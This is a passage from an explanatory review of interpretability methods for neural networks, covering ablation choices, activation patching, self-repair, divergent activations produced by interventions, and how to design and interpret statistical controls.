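Suppose a unit has a mean of 5 and always lies between 4 and 6, and the network answers "yes" when the unit is above 3, so it normally answers "yes" to every input. Setting the unit to zero changes every answer to "no", while setting it to its mean or resampling it changes none of them. Adding noise to a value of 5 changes the answer about 2% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 25% of the time if the standard deviation is 3.

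A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that the unit is essential, and one who used only mean ablation would conclude that it does nothing. Both are partly right, because the network depends on the unit being high but not on where its value falls between 4 and 6. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

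### One switch for every kind of removal

Geiger and colleagues represent ablation as a coarse causal model in which the output depends on the input and on a binary variable Z, which records whether the component is ablated. When Z is 0, the coarse model gives the same output as the network. When Z is 1, it produces whatever degraded behaviour the researcher expects, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs after erasing the concept "dog".

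To translate the network's state into this model, they set Z to 0 if the component has exactly the value that the current input would normally give it, and to 1, meaning ablated, otherwise. If the unit in the example would normally be 5.2, then 0, 3.5, 5 and 5.1 all count as ablated, although only 0 changes the answer. A coarse model that outputs "no" whenever Z is 1 is therefore right about zero ablation but wrong about mean ablation.

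Geiger and colleagues avoid this contradiction by allowing only one chosen ablation in each analysis. The coarse model then has to be right only about that ablation, just as the norm qualified as a cause when the only allowed interventions rescaled one vector. This works well for describing a single experiment, but it neither assumes nor shows anything about other ways of switching the component off. They also point out that the model has no variable for the values a concept can take, so an ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but not how it uses it.

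### Deleting a constant

Zero and mean ablation can differ enormously in real models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the few individual entries that make activations at attention sinks so large. For a short sentence, a layer's output in LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 entries, at most four of which are massive. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141 across texts.

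They replaced these entries in the first layer that contains them. They then measured accuracy on five sets of questions and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
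| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive entries work as fixed biases, which the model needs but which carry almost no information about the text. They needed both ablations to reach this conclusion, because zeroing alone would have suggested that the entries hold vital information, and mean replacement alone would have suggested that they were useless.

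### Noise and word replacement

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of removing information from a prompt before patching. One adds strong noise to the vectors that represent the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". They then restored parts of the network to their original activations and checked which parts brought back the original answer.

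In GPT-2 XL, the noise method produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of where the model retrieves facts. Across versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement.

They found a likely reason in the task of naming the person who receives something, which Makelov and colleagues also used. Some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and on ordinary prompts they give it 58% of their attention. After word replacement, the heads showed the same pattern with the two names swapped. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides them recovered all of the preference for the right name after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

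The noise therefore seems to have disturbed the heads that use the information, as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't dismiss every result from noise, but they recommend word replacement where suitable words exist, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary prompt. In some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

### Optimal ablation

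Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can harm a model's performance in two ways. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. *Spoofing* is the harm from what the replacement conveys instead, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one or put the model in a state unlike those it encountered in training. Researchers measuring a component's importance usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

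Suppose the unit in the example is 2 on a quarter of inputs and 6 on the rest. Its mean is still 5, and the network now answers "no" on that quarter. Zero ablation makes every answer "no", which changes 75% of answers. Mean ablation makes every answer "yes", which changes 25%. Resampling changes 37.5%. All three remove everything the unit conveyed about the input, so the differences between them must come from the replacement values.

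*Optimal ablation* replaces the component with the constant a* that does the least damage on average. If M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component has the value a, then

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. In the example, any constant above 3 is optimal and changes 25% of answers. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Resampling, for instance, uses 6 three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise, and 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 75% = 37.5%. Noise ablation falls outside this result because the noisy value still depends on the input.

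In a real model there is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 33% of the damage from mean ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 11% of that from zeroing. They attribute the rest of the damage from those three methods to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

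Optimal ablation is a good way to measure how much a model depends on the information a component carries about its input. But its definition counts the loss of a useful constant as spoofing. The massive entries in LLaMA2 would probably score as nearly unimportant under optimal ablation, because replacing them with their means does almost no damage. That score would mislead an engineer who planned to delete them. A component's optimal constant also depends on the task and the measure of damage.

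### When agreement is informative

Several recent studies report that zero and mean ablation agree. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999. But the average activations in these models were only about 0.0001 or smaller, so setting a unit to its mean was almost the same as setting it to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often differed significantly from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The near-perfect agreement in the other models is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are interchangeable in general.

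*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on a set of mathematical word problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered them by about 6%. These results support the claim that the model depends on problem-specific information from those heads, since mean ablation keeps their average output. The support would be stronger if the heads' average outputs were far from zero.

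Two ablation methods can agree on how much a component matters without showing what it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and MLP layers that five language models use for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. The accuracy drops from zeroing these parts and from setting them to their means had a correlation of 0.97. But with one of the paper's two methods for choosing the parts, removing those chosen for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as removing those chosen for the task itself. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation. Both kinds of ablation therefore support the claim that the models need these parts, but count against the claim that the parts are specific to one task.

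The choice of ablation method can also matter for one question and not for another. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the same MLP layer in GPT-2 Small was the most important for recalling facts whether the researchers zeroed its output, replaced it with its mean or swapped in the output from another input, but the sizes of the effects differed. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that seemed responsible for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it instead kept those components and ablated everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and in 3% with resampling. Zeroing the rest of the network also deletes the components that oppose the prediction, which can make the kept components look more sufficient than they are.

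Agreement therefore supports a causal claim when the replacements differ substantially and all of them remove what the claim is about, such as information about the current input. Disagreement is often as useful. If zeroing does much more harm than mean replacement, the network probably relies on the component's usual level. If resampling does more harm than mean replacement, as with the unit that is either 2 or 6, the resampled values may carry false information about the input.

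### Self-repair

A component may have a large role even if every ablation method produces only a small effect, because later components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair using the *logit* of the correct next word, the score the model turns into a probability. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to this logit without passing through later components. If the direct effect is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct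 effect, so removing the head raised the logit.

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP layer changing its output. Before computing the logits, a language model divides its activation by a number proportional to the activation's norm. Suppose the activation is (8, 6) and the logit is the first entry divided by the norm, which is 8/10 = 0.8. A head that contributed (2, 0) has a direct effect of 2/10 = 0.2. Without that head, the activation is (6, 6) and the logit is 6/8.49, or about 0.71. The logit falls by about 0.09 instead of 0.2 because the norm has also fallen. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. The change in the norm also depends on the method of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where its direct effect was largest, the normalizing factor fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean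 ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain much of the rest by components that were already opposing the ablated one. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just deleting these core neurons, they varied their activations between the values for matching true and false statements. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the other statement's value minus the current one's, then setting the neuron to v is a dose of

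λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one. On the true statement, setting it to its mean of 5 is a dose of 0, and resampling gives 1 or −1. Setting it to zero is a dose of −5, which moves it past the midpoint, five times as far as the false statement would. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +5, which makes the original signal five times as strong. Mean ablation isn't always a dose of 0, because the midpoint varies from pair to pair. In these experiments it gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

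Between −1 and 1, the contributions of most later components that Ahmad and colleagues examined changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of 81 such components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were *counterweights*, which opposed the core's signal in the unmodified model. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight's contribution to the margin for the correct answer rose from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two others well. The contribution of a component that switched on only after damage would instead have stayed level at first and then risen.

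This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is the removal of opposition that was already present before the ablation. But the evidence comes mainly from one kind of question. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the components because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity, and they accept that other components might become active only after an ablation.

Suppose an early unit adds 2 to the correct logit, and a later counterweight subtracts 1.5 in response. Zeroing the early unit lowers the logit by only 0.5. If the unit's usual value carries the whole signal and its average is near zero, mean ablation has the same effect, because it also removes the counterweight's response. Adding more ablation methods would not reveal the unit's larger role, but removing the unit while holding the later components at their normal outputs would lower the logit by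 the full 2. That larger figure is the right one for explaining how the intact network reached its answer, while 0.5 is right for predicting the effect of deleting the unit.

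## Activations the network would not produce by itself

Setting a unit to zero, doubling a vector or adding a steering direction can give a network an activation that no input would produce. Realization independence requires all admissible activations with the same value of the statistic to have the same effect, so a statistic can pass or fail depending on whether we admit activations like these.

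If we admit every mathematically possible activation, almost every statistic fails, because training rarely makes a network respond identically to all vectors with the same norm or all matrices with the same entropy. If we admit only the activations that actual inputs produce, a statistic like the norm passes regardless of how the network uses it, because few pairs among a million recorded activations will have exactly the same norm, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

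Comparing activations with similar norms avoids this problem, but a strict rule would still exclude most interventions. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions about a language model's architecture and training, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that any prompt produces. Prompts produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, so an activation shifted by a steering vector will almost certainly miss them all. This is true even of a tiny shift, so the theorem doesn't show that steered activations are unusual in any way that affects the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

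Researchers therefore usually apply a looser standard. The *natural distribution* consists of the activations a network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. An activation is *divergent* if it falls outside this distribution, which in practice means it is far from the recorded examples.

### Leaving the disc

Satchel Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching produces divergent activations. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one of them is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the first unit's value from the first activation into the second gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

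√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

No swap can go further, because neither coordinate of a point in the disc can exceed r. If the disc is centred on zero, the swap also raises the norm 41% above its natural maximum, although the experimenter meant to change only one unit.

The same thing happens with almost any other shape. Suppose that no swap ever leaves the natural set, and choose for each unit any value it takes in some natural activation. We can start from one natural activation and patch in the chosen values one at a time, so the full combination must also belong to the natural set. The only convex sets that contain all such combinations are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and we have little reason to expect a network's activations to fill a box.

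Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two average activations; sparse autoencoders, which replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction; and distributed alignment search, which learns a direction to patch. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from natural ones than two comparable sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

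### Changes that later layers ignore

Divergence does no harm to many claims if the rest of the network ignores it. Let ψ be the function that the later layers compute, and X a set of activations. The *behavioural null-space* is the set of changes that never affect the result:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

In the network y = h₁, adding (0, 100) to the activations (0.6, 0.8) gives a norm of about 101, which may be far larger than any the network would produce by itself, but the output is still 0.6. This divergence does not undermine the claim that h₁ determines the output. Much of the noise that raised the effective dimension of ResNet18 was also in directions that do not affect the output.

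The same change can invalidate a claim about an intermediate step. Suppose a later unit computes h₂ − h₃. Adding 5 to both entries leaves that unit unchanged, so the change is in the null-space, but each entry's contribution changes by 5. Measuring h₂'s contribution alone would then give a figure that doesn't apply to the unedited network. A change can also alter several middle layers and cancel out before the output. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can cover every claim.

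### The expected answer by another route

A divergent activation can also produce the expected behaviour through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which four numbers feed three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

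| Activation | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

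Both edits succeed, and both produce scores that natural A activations also get. The first edit works only through u₃, which is zero for every natural activation, while the second works through u₁, as the first natural A does. Both edited activations are divergent, but only the first misrepresents how the network recognizes class A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. For the first edit, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of zero, and they take this as confirmation that the edit worked only because of its divergence. But the second edited activation, which used a normal unit, moves to the same point and also loses its effect. This happens because the network doesn't classify that point as A. The point is the average of the two natural A activations, but a point between natural activations isn't necessarily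 natural.

The other harmful case is a *dormant change*, which has no visible effect in the contexts tested but alters behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value c and three class scores:

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. When c is 0, the first edited activation scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C, so the network answers A, as intended. When c is 1, the score for C rises to 0.5 and the network answers C. None of the four natural activations gives C until c exceeds 1.25. If an experimenter tested only low values of c, the intervention would appear to work perfectly. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice, so they recommend reporting any divergence and varying the context.

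### Training edits to look natural

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a *counterfactual latent loss* to distributed alignment search. Suppose an edit should leave one variable with value a and another with value b. They average natural activations that have those values, call the average h*, and penalize an edited activation ĥ for differing from it:

total loss = behavioural loss + ε[½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)],

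where ε sets the weight of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In a small artificial task with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty, applied to the causal directions, cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes that the search had not seen.

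The main drawback is that someone must find natural activations with the right combination of values, and the labels come from the hypothesis being tested. Few suitable examples occurred in the language model's dataset, so the researchers had to generate an input for each intervention. The method can't be used when a combination never occurs naturally. It also penalizes harmless as well as harmful divergence, and the four-unit network shows that an average such as h* may be a poor target. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

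### Distance is a poor guide

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from natural activations reveals hidden pathways. The experiments used four language models on two tasks: choosing between "he" and "she", and choosing between singular and plural verbs. Liu and Chen planted pathways in the models, with thresholds set so that no prompt in the test set activated them. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

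Two common measures of distance did worse than chance on the pronoun task in every model. The researchers scored each measure by how often it rated an intervention that succeeded through a planted pathway as farther from natural activations than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5, and these measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations, probably because a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal route may need a larger one.

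A test on later layers worked much better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while forcing later units to stay within the ranges they have on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If the preference for the answer then shrank, the intervention had depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

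In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range units. But when the researchers made distributed alignment search avoid the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range activity. The low rate for standard methods is also only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed in range.

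Searching for effective edits makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways drove individual units out of range, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mostly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For anyone who wants an explanation, the penalty is worth the lower success rate, and it targets the harm more directly than keeping the edited activation close to natural ones.

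### Should explanations use only ordinary states?

Many researchers think an explanation of ordinary behaviour should rest on states the network ordinarily enters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) give some of the best evidence for this view in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven days of the week form a loop. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle of the loop, and the model's probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Steering along a curve fitted to the loop moves the probability through the days in order. Across four such tasks, steering along the curve kept outputs on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than straight-line steering did. When the researchers instead searched for activations that would produce natural outputs,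 the paths they found bent towards the same curve, which is a good reason to think the model uses it.

Very large edits also call for caution. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered Qwen to turn verbs into the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish, starting from prompts with scrambled examples. For reference, they measured the effect of patching in activations from a prompt with correct examples at the chosen layer and all later ones. Steering at one layer achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between activations on the two kinds of prompt. Shrinking the vectors to the natural length left less than 2% of the effect. Patching in the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone also did almost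 nothing, so the steering didn't work by recreating the natural activation there. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so we can't tell how common this result is.

On the opposing view, causal claims describe what would happen under changes, including changes that never occur naturally. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) holds that a simplified model should match the network under corresponding manipulations as well as on ordinary inputs. Researchers should then state which interventions they are averaging over, for instance by specifying an intervention kernel, because swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5.

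The best argument for this view is that natural activations may not distinguish between rival causes. If every natural activation of the network y = h₁ points along (0.6, 0.8), only a divergent one such as (0.6, 1.91) can show that the norm isn't responsible for the output. Banning divergent activations would make it impossible to rule out the norm in this case.

One compromise is to allow only *input-restricted interventions*, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines as those whose values come from running the network on actual inputs. But different units can take their values from different inputs, so the combination may still be divergent, as in the disc. Nor does the restriction exclude misleading routes. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer computes

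y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so the two cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly as if h₂ carried the decision. Every value came from a real input, but the natural decision depends on h₃ and h₄. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

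### Which claims need which realizers

Some claims can be tested using only natural activations. One example is the claim that the output is 0.6 times the norm on ordinary inputs, which is true of the network whose activations all point along (0.6, 0.8). An engineer could use this claim to predict the output on those inputs, but not to control the network by changing h₂.

A claim that a procedure controls a behaviour should be tested on the activations the procedure will produce, whether natural or not. Liu and Chen acknowledge that unusual computation may be acceptable for this kind of claim. Someone who only wants Spanish answers doesn't need the steering vector to act through the usual units. Dormant changes matter more, because the vector may be used in untested contexts where those changes could affect behaviour.

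If a statistic is all that matters about an activation under any change, then all activations with the same value of the statistic must have the same effect, including those the network would not produce by itself. The norm meets this standard in the network y = h₁² + h₂², where the output depends only on the norm. Most explanations don't require a standard this strict, and few statistics of a large network would meet it.

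It is hardest to decide which activations can test the mechanism claim, that the unmodified network produces its behaviour through the statistic. Tests should use natural realizers first, because the claim is about them. If these can't distinguish between rival variables, tests can also use divergent realizers, provided the later layers process them as they process ordinary activations. The activation (0.6, 1.91) meets this condition because the output still comes from h₁ in the usual way. In the four-unit network, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) doesn't, because its effect comes from a unit that is otherwise silent. The condition is difficult to verify in a large model, since later layers may compensate for an edit and no current test reliably detects unusual combinations of units.

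If researchers know what the later layers should do with a value, they can check whether those layers do it after the value is edited. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of the activation for the current state, leaving the written text alone. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match the new move, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one particular answer.

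## Testing a statistic by holding it fixed

To test whether a summary statistic determines a behaviour, an experimenter must change the statistic in several different ways, and also hold it fixed while changing the activation in other ways. If the statistic does determine the behaviour, every way of setting it to a given value will have the same effect, and changes that preserve its value will have no effect.

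Neither varying the statistic nor holding it fixed is enough on its own. In the network y = h₁, rescaling one vector gave a perfect straight line of output against norm, even though the network doesn't use the norm. And if later layers don't use an activation, the network's output will stay the same whatever statistic the experimenter holds fixed.

Some statistics are easy to hold fixed. Rotating an activation preserves its norm, and adding a vector orthogonal to a probe's direction preserves the probe's score. Rotating a matrix's singular vectors preserves its spectral entropy, as do some changes to its singular values. For example, energy shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.693, and so do shares of 0.773, 0.1135 and 0.1135, but only in the second case does a single pattern dominate. A thorough test of entropy would change both the directions and the shares while holding entropy fixed.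 Researchers can also find pairs of recorded activations with nearly the same value of the statistic and patch one in place of the other.

The best changes to make are those that should matter if a rival explanation is correct. For example, Plattner and colleagues removed the harmful directions from their 3D networks and left the entropy almost unchanged.

### What the results support

| Moving the statistic by unlike routes | Holding it fixed and changing the realizer | What this supports |
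|---|---|---|
| Every route has the same effect | No effect | The statistic determines the behaviour, over the values and realizers tested |
| Every route shifts the average behaviour equally | Behaviour changes | The statistic is one of several relevant variables |
| Some routes have an effect and others have none | Behaviour changes | The cause is probably something the effective routes have in common |
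| The average behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes | The activation matters, but the statistic has no consistent effect |
| No route has an effect | No effect | The behaviour doesn't depend on this activation, or later layers compensate |
| Routes to the same value have different effects | No effect | The experimenter tried too few kinds of realizer |

The two results in the last row contradict each other. If two routes bring the same starting activation to norm 2 but give different outputs, their endpoints are two realizers of norm 2 with different effects. An experimenter who then finds that realizers make no difference must have compared realizers that were too similar.

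### How much of the variation the statistic explains

Suppose we test the network y = h₁ with three directions at each of two norms.

| Direction | Output at norm 1 | Output at norm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

We can split the variance of the output into two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y | s]) + E[Var(y | s)].

The first part is the variance between the average outputs at different values s of the statistic. The second is the average variance among realizers of the same value. The total variance is (0.36 + 0 + 0.36 + 1.44 + 0 + 1.44)/6 = 0.6. The average output is 0 at both values of the norm, so the norm explains none of this variance. Someone who only rescaled (0.6, 0.8) would see just the first row of the table and conclude that the norm explains all of the variance, with a slope of 0.6.

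The norm still matters a little, though. The average outputs for the three directions are 0.9, 0 and −0.9, so direction explains 0.54 of the total variance of 0.6, or 90%. The other 10% comes from norm and direction in combination, because doubling the norm doubles the direction's effect. An experimenter who compared only the averages would miss this.

These percentages also depend on which realizers we include. Without the third direction, the norm would explain about 9% of the variance. Realization independence is stricter and doesn't depend on the mix, because it requires zero variance among realizers at every value. If a language model picks its words partly at random, its output will vary even when the activation stays the same, so the experimenter has to run each realizer several times and check whether realizers differ by more than repeated runs of the same realizer do.

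### When "no difference" is good evidence

Suppose we replace an activation with another of the same norm in 100 independent runs, and the model's answer never changes. If the true rate of change is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.0295. So the data are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. For n runs without a change, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs.

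The limit's scope depends on what varied between runs. If all 100 runs used the same replacement on different prompts, the limit applies only to that replacement. If each run used a different activation drawn from an intervention kernel, the limit applies to that kernel's mix of realizers.

Comparing two rates takes many more runs. If two realizers each produce a Spanish answer in 10 of 20 runs, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 31 percentage points either way. A small experiment will often find no significant difference because it is small. To show that two realizers have the same effect, researchers should choose in advance an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of five points and rates near 50%, this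 takes about 770 runs per realizer.

The right margin depends on the size of the statistic's effect. A five-point difference between realizers is minor if moving the statistic changes the rate by 60 points, but not if it changes the rate by six.

Researchers also need to set a tolerance for how closely a control must match the statistic. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tested whether randomness in an agent's actions could alone explain its behaviour. The researchers required the entropy of a control's actions to be within 0.15 of the main agent's under each of four ways of classifying actions. The best candidate had a gap of 1.171 on its worst classification. They were right not to call it an entropy-matched control, because a comparison with so large a gap couldn't show what happens at equal entropy.

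### Matching the value, the size or the output

A control edit can match the main edit in the statistic's value, the size of the edit, or the change in output, but matching one doesn't ensure that the others match. Suppose the main edit doubles the activation (0.6, 0.8) in the network y = h₁.

| Edit | New activation | Size of edit | Norm | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 | +0.6 |
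| Control with the same norm | (0.6, 1.91) | 1.11 | 2 | 0 |
| Control of the same size | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 0.89 | −1 |
| Control with the same change in output | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.44 | +0.6 |

Doubling is the shortest edit that brings this norm to 2, so no other edit of the same size can reach that norm. We need longer edits to match both the norm and the edit size. The activations (1.6, −1.2) and (−1.6, 1.2) both have norm 2 and are both about 2.24 away from the starting point, but they give outputs of 1.6 and −1.6. The norm and the size of the edit are therefore not enough to explain the output.

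Most published controls match only the size of the intervention. Srivastav's random vectors, for example, had the same length as the steering vector but hardly moved the language coordinate.

Researchers also have to decide how to measure the size of an edit. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted neurons selective for one language towards their average activations on other languages. As a control, it shifted an equal number of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In SmolLM3-3B, shifting the selected neurons damaged the target language by 1.395 on the paper's scale, while shifting the random ones damaged it by 0.010. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts damaged the target language and the others equally, by 0.013. This is strong evidence that it matters which neurons are shifted. But matching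 the number of standard deviations doesn't match the length of the edit, because a shift of one standard deviation is a hundred times longer for a neuron with a standard deviation of 10 than for one with 0.1.

The effect of a random control also varies by task. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), when random neurons were perturbed with the same budget as the main edit, a model could usually still add numbers correctly or answer in fluent English. In a sorting task, the perturbation disrupted the order without reversing it. A researcher who measured only whether the list was in the right order could mistake this damage for control over the direction of sorting.

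Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose controls that match the change in output. Their method steers LLaMA-3 8B to begin its answers in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt doesn't specify a language. A sceptic might suspect that the edit only flattens the probabilities of the next word, so that Hindi words gain along with many others. One control therefore changes the entropy of those probabilities by the same amount as the main edit. Another matches the KL divergence,

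KL = Σ p′ log(p′/p),

which measures how far the edited probabilities p′ have moved from the original ones, p. The paper labels the numbers in two of its appendix tables as placeholders, so its results deserve little weight, but the design is still a useful example.

The entropy in these controls is a property of the output and has no fixed relation to the spectral entropy of an activation. Matching the output's entropy and KL divergence also doesn't determine the language. Suppose the next word is English with probability 0.8, Hindi with 0.1 and Spanish with 0.1. Swapping the probabilities of English and Hindi makes the model answer in Hindi, while swapping English and Spanish makes it answer in Spanish. Both edits leave the entropy unchanged and have a KL divergence of 1.46. So if a matched control doesn't produce Hindi, we can conclude that the amount of change in the output doesn't explain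 the Hindi, but we still don't know which property of the activation does.

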